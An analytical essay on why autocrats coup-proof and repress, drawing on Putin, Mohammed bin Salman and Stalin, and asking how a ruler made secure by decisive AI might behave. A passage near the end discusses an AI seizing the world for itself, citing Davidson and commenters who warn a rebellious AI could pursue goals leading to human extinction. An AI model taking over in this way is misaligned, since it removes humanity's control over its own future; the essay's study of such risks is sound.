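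The Yemen war is hard to attribute to a secure ruler's ambition, because Mohammed bin Salman was still competing for the succession when it began and a quick victory would have helped him. He kept fighting for more than four years after he had gained control at home, then accepted a truce while Yemeni missiles and drones were hitting Saudi cities and oil plants. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from hunger, disease and other indirect causes.

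After Mohammed bin Salman defeated his armed rivals, he continued to repress critics who could not have staged a coup. American intelligence concluded that he had approved an operation to capture or kill Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who lived abroad, which he denies. In May 2018, a few weeks before the government let women drive, the police arrested women who had campaigned for that right. He may have wanted the reform to look like his gift rather than their achievement. He may also have feared that open criticism would encourage the princes he had humiliated, one of whom, Mohammed bin Nayef, he had arrested in 2020.

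### Putin's guard and Putin's war

Putin created Russia's National Guard in April 2016 from the interior ministry's troops and riot police. It had several hundred thousand members and answered directly to him. Its commander, Viktor Zolotov, had run Putin's bodyguard for 13 years. Quinlivan thinks a parallel military needs weapons like the army's. The new Guard had few of these, so it was better suited to controlling crowds than to fighting mutinous tank battalions.

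By early 2022 Putin had little to fear from any politician. A constitutional change allowed him to stay in office until 2036, and Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition leader, was in prison. That February he invaded Ukraine. Some National Guard units drove towards Kyiv with riot gear, apparently expecting to police a city that had already fallen. In one southern region, 115 guardsmen refused to go and lost their jobs.

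In the summer before he invaded Ukraine, Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests that he wanted to restore something he thought had been taken from Russia. But he also described a Western-armed Ukraine as a threat, and a democracy next door might have encouraged Russians to demand one themselves. Either ambition or fear could have led him to invade, so we can't tell from the invasion which one did.

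Egorov and Sonin's earlier model explained why rulers choose mediocre deputies. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how repression and disastrous decisions reinforce each other in an autocracy. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall, but it also makes a fall worse for him, because more victims want revenge. He then values loyalty in his subordinates more and competence less, so nobody well informed is in a position to stop a mistake.

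An example with invented numbers shows how this could make a ruler value extra security more as he becomes safer. Suppose holding power is worth 1 to him. If he governs mildly, he has a 30% chance of losing power but could then retire in comfort, which is worth 0.7. If he represses his opponents, the chance falls to 10%, but retirement is worth only 0.2 because he might end up in prison. He chooses repression because its expected value is slightly higher (0.92 against 0.91). His risk has fallen by two-thirds, but removing another percentage point of it is now worth almost three times as much to him (0.008 instead of 0.003).

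The war also created a new danger for Putin at home. Wagner, a mercenary company funded by the Russian state and run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had about 50,000 men in Ukraine at its peak, most of them recruited from prisons. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered fighters in groups like Wagner to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Prigozhin then accepted a deal and turned back. He said he wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and he did not call for Putin's removal, so by his own account this was a mutiny rather than a coup attempt.

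Hardly any soldiers joined Prigozhin, but few on the ground tried to stop him either. Such inaction is a danger in Paine's theory. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. Putin signed a law that August allowing the National Guard to have heavy weapons.

Putin could not pursue his aims abroad without arming people who might use their weapons against him at home. A ruler with obedient machines would not need to arm such people, so fear of his own army would not stop him from attacking his neighbours.

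### Stalin's terror

Stalin had defeated his open rivals by the end of 1929, expelling Leon Trotsky from the country and driving Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Nikolai Bukharin out of the leadership. He began his largest campaign of political killing more than seven years later. Soviet police records list the number of people executed for political crimes each year.

| Year | Executions |
|---|---|
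| 1936 | 1,118 |
| 1937 | 353,074 |
| 1938 | 328,618 |
| 1939 | 2,552 |
| 1940 | 1,649 |

Some victims of Stalin's Great Terror could in principle have threatened him. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Three of the Soviet Union's five marshals also died. But most victims had no power. An order of July 1937 gave each region a quota of former kulaks (better-off peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements" to punish. The quotas totalled about 76,000 people to be shot and 193,000 to be sent to camps. Local officials asked for larger quotas, Moscow agreed, and the police eventually shot about 387,000 people under that order alone.

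The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin was preparing for war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader. If so, his fear had moved from his colleagues to whole categories of the population. Other historians emphasize his wish to eliminate party members who had a following, or local officials who protected themselves by denouncing others. The quotas fit Khlevniuk's explanation best, because a ruler who feared only party rivals would not need to shoot peasants in Siberia.

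Stalin's fear could be satisfied for a time, since he ended the mass operations in November 1938 and executions fell by more than 99%. But it came back. In 1949 and 1950 he purged the party leadership of Leningrad, and in the last months of his life the police were arresting Kremlin doctors for an imaginary plot to murder Soviet leaders. By then he had nuclear weapons, a victorious army and no serious rival.

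In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. That might be true if the copies wanted to preserve Stalinism, but if they shared Stalin's desire to be in charge, the original would have had good reason to fear them.

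### Personal rule, war and repression

Three rulers are too few to establish a pattern, and historians remember the terrible ones best. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) covers many more and compares how often different kinds of autocracy start military conflicts. In a civilian party regime, powerful colleagues can punish a leader who blunders into a war, and they tend to be sceptical of force. In a junta, those colleagues are officers, who are more willing to use force. In a personalist regime, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a belligerent leader.

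Weeks found large differences among autocracies, and civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Reverse causation may partly explain the result for juntas, because countries with hostile neighbours are more likely to end up under military rule. This objection is weaker for the result on personalist rulers.

According to Weeks, personalist rulers are more warlike because nobody stops them and because the kind of man who wins absolute power tends to be readier to use force already. If the lack of restraint is the main cause, AI that freed a cautious party leader from his colleagues could make him more dangerous. If the type of man is the main cause, AI might not change how that leader behaved, but it would let an existing strongman do far more damage. Neither effect makes war certain. If, hypothetically, personalist regimes started a conflict in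 8% of years and others in 4%, the personalist regimes would still start none in 92% of years.

In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that repression increases as a dictator gathers more power into his own hands. They used data that record degrees of personal rule instead of sorting regimes into types.

Part of that link could come from how researchers measure personal rule. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists the items in a score developed by Joseph Wright, one of Frantz's co-authors. Like the measure Way and Weeks used, the score counts several forms of coup-proofing, and some, such as purges of officers, are already close to repression. The repression might also come first, if rulers use it to become dominant. Still, purging colonels and jailing journalists are different acts, and there is no obvious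 reason for them to go together unless unchecked rulers are freer to do both or more afraid.

That ambiguity limits what we can infer from the statistics about a ruler with decisive AI. The dominant rulers in the data had few colleagues to restrain them, but many were in danger of a violent end. Decisive AI would remove both the danger and any remaining restraint. Repression should then fall if personalist rulers repress because they are afraid, but rise if they repress because nobody can object.

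### What a secure ruler might want

Secure rulers might pursue conquest. An article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on totalitarian regimes that might last for millennia notes that many totalitarian regimes have been expansionist, though attempts to seize large territories have been very rare for about 50 years. Conquest has become less attractive partly because an occupier needs many soldiers to hold down a hostile population, and AI would reduce that need. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

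A ruler who disarmed everyone else might only want to stop anyone from building a rival AI, not to take their land. Foreign domination would therefore be weak evidence of his final aims, as a purge is, because a ruler might do either just to stay secure.

A secure ruler might want to live longer. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. This wish is easy to satisfy alongside other wishes, and his subjects could benefit too if he shared the life-extending medicine.

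Wealth is a less convincing aim for someone who already controls a state, though people's wants grow with their means. The plans of Saudi Arabia's crown prince for Neom included the Line, a city 170 kilometres long between two mirrored walls 500 metres high. Its only purpose seems to be the prestige of having built it. Prestige requires an audience, which might give a ruler a reason to keep other people around and try to impress them.

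In replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, LessWrong commenters debated how far that reason goes. One argued that once people have met their physical needs, they mostly want something from other people, whether love or terror, and that AI imitations would not satisfy them. Another replied that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator might replace his peers with them. Both agreed that a ruler could want people around without treating them well; one who wants everyone to cower needs living subjects as much as one who wants friends.

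Some rulers want to remake society, and they have been among the most destructive. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and killed about a quarter of its people while trying to create a purely agrarian communist country. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It defines fanaticism as complete moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Security would not satisfy a fanatical ruler, who needs it only in order to start remaking society.

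Some rulers also pursue cruelty for its own sake. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes how Hitler had the 1944 plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler watched the film repeatedly. The plot was already over, so the film made him no safer than the executions already had. Stalin and Mao gave detailed instructions for torture.

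Finally, a secure ruler might keep looking for enemies. AI could identify them more accurately, which ought to spare many innocent people, but it would also make everyone else dispensable. Suppose a ruler values his position at 1,000,000, and a general has a one in 1,000 chance of ever overthrowing him. The expected loss from keeping the general is 1,000, so if his services are worth 5,000, the ruler keeps him. Now suppose AI cuts the chance of overthrow to one in 100,000 and does the general's job so well that his services are worth only 1. The expected loss falls to 10, but that is still more than his services are worth, so the ruler now has a reason to remove him even though the general is much less dangerous.

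A ruler with decisive AI could retire a general to a villa instead of shooting him, and in an AI economy the villa would cost almost nothing. Xi, by comparison, has to fill every post he empties, which must limit how many generals he can purge.

### The case for hope

Much of the harm autocrats have done came from need or error. They exploited peasants because they needed grain, and killed rivals who might otherwise have killed them. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, tens of millions of people starved while frightened officials reported record harvests. A ruler with decisive AI would not need his subjects' grain and could get accurate harvest reports on demand.

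Davidson makes a similar point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. People with dark personalities often treat others badly because they benefit from it. Someone who already leads the world and has everything they want has less to gain this way, so they might behave better once their power is secure.

Generosity would also become very cheap. Suppose a ruler has resources *W*, gives an amount *g* to everyone else and keeps the rest. Each doubling of his own share pleases him equally, and so does each doubling of theirs, except that he cares about theirs only *w* times as much. He then chooses *g* to maximise

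ln(W − g) + w × ln(g),

which gives

g = W × w / (1 + w).

A ruler who cares about everyone else together only 1% as much as about himself (w = 0.01) gives away about 1% of the country's output. In a poor country, that would leave everyone else in famine. If AI had made the economy a thousand times larger, that 1% would be about ten times everything the country produces today.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A ruler who valued each extra star system as much as the last would keep nearly everything, however much he had. And a ruler who provided generously for his subjects might still forbid them to criticise him, as several Gulf monarchies do.

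A commenter in the LessWrong discussion doubted that people ever feel their needs are met and turn to helping others. Most people in rich countries keep wanting more and give little of what they have to strangers, and luxuries such as air conditioning come to feel like necessities. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects a dictator to become selfless. It is a weaker objection to the argument that helping others would take little of what he has, since that argument needs him to give up only 1%.

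A more ambitious hope is that a safe ruler with honest advice would slowly become a better person, since he would have no enemies to hate and centuries to think. But he could tell his AI to flatter him, and comfort does not reliably make people reflect. *Alignment to Evil* presents the objection that the dictator is unlikely to stay psychologically human for long. He might merge with his AI, and might remove the human habit of letting abstract arguments change his values. MacAskill expects that people will be able to lock in their own beliefs, so a zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion. A ruler who did this in his first year would gain nothing from having centuries to think.

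### The case for alarm

Althaus and Baumann focus on the kind of person who wins power. They describe malevolence through four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The first two often come with a craving for power and may help people get it, so malevolent people are probably over-represented among leaders. The most dangerous have good self-control and hide their malevolence, and many dictators have passed for selfless visionaries.

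Most malevolent rulers have so far needed human helpers, who could tire, refuse orders or wait for the ruler to die. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to stop him. The suffering might never end if he also controlled the world and did not age.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. Historians may find signs of a dark personality in a leader because he did terrible things, and political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better than character does. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make the long-term risks worse. They also name autocratic leaders who did considerable good, among them Marcus Aurelius, Kemal Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. These examples show that leaders with similar powers can govern very differently, which would be less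 likely if personality mattered little.

Davidson shares the worry about selection. He compares a human who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself, and leans towards thinking the human would be worse. Developers can reward an AI for kindness throughout its training, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people. If an AI took over, its training would have partly failed, but it might still have decent values. A human who took over would probably be self-obsessed and might be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI.

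One commenter replied that a rebellious AI would have unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to human extinction, while almost no competent person wants everyone dead. As long as people are alive, the commenter added, things could improve later. Another commenter answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test what people would do with it. In this commenter's view, Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed it, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth without any loss to himself.

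We can't settle the comparison here because it depends too much on guesses about future AI. But that last point applies to any human ruler with decisive AI. Although we know how dictators treat the people they need, we know very little about how they would treat people they didn't need.

In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a defender of the article argues that fanatics and malevolent rulers are more dangerous than "pure conquerors", who want only power. A pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever, and might be willing to bargain or change his mind. This seems right about the very worst outcomes, but a pure conqueror might still leave billions of people with nothing because he never thought about them.

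The possible outcomes therefore vary widely, depending largely on who is in charge. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose, for illustration, that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses or being malevolent. If four such leaders had to agree before they could turn a shared AI project into an autocracy, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that their characters are unrelated, which is doubtful in a decade when many countries elect strongmen. But in an autocracy a single leader decides, and the chance that he has such traits is presumably well above 20%.

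### Why coup-proofing reveals so little about aims

Saddam Hussein wanted to dominate the Gulf, Khomeini wanted an Islamic republic, and the Saudi kings mostly wanted to keep their family on the throne. All of them built parallel militaries because each had to stay in power to get what he wanted.

Suppose that half of all autocrats care only about staying in power, and that 95% of these coup-proof their regimes. The other half have some further goal, and 85% of them also coup-proof, while the rest are too careless or busy to do so. Learning that a ruler has coup-proofed his regime then raises the probability that he cares only about power from 50% to about 53%. Even thirty years of guards, purges and informers would be very weak evidence of what he wanted them for.

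Quinlivan warned that coup-proofing is only one part of a regime's politics. He thought the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian leaders had developed their systems by trial and error, and had ended up devoting much of their energy to protection without necessarily foreseeing that they would.

However, a ruler may keep guarding against coups after he is secure, out of habit or because he rose by spotting conspiracies and enjoys finding them. Stalin's last purges look a little like this. The record of coup-proofing would be a good guide to such a ruler's later behaviour, but only because he had kept the habit after he stopped needing it.

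How rulers use spare money and freedom is better evidence of what they want than how they protect themselves, especially when those uses make them less safe. Putin risked his position by invading Ukraine, and his 2021 essay on the country gave some warning that he might. Mohammed bin Salman's first years as defence minister were a fair guide to what he did after defeating his cousins in the struggle for power. Observers could learn more about how an autocrat would use decisive AI from his speeches, hobbies and building plans than from the number of guards outside his palace.
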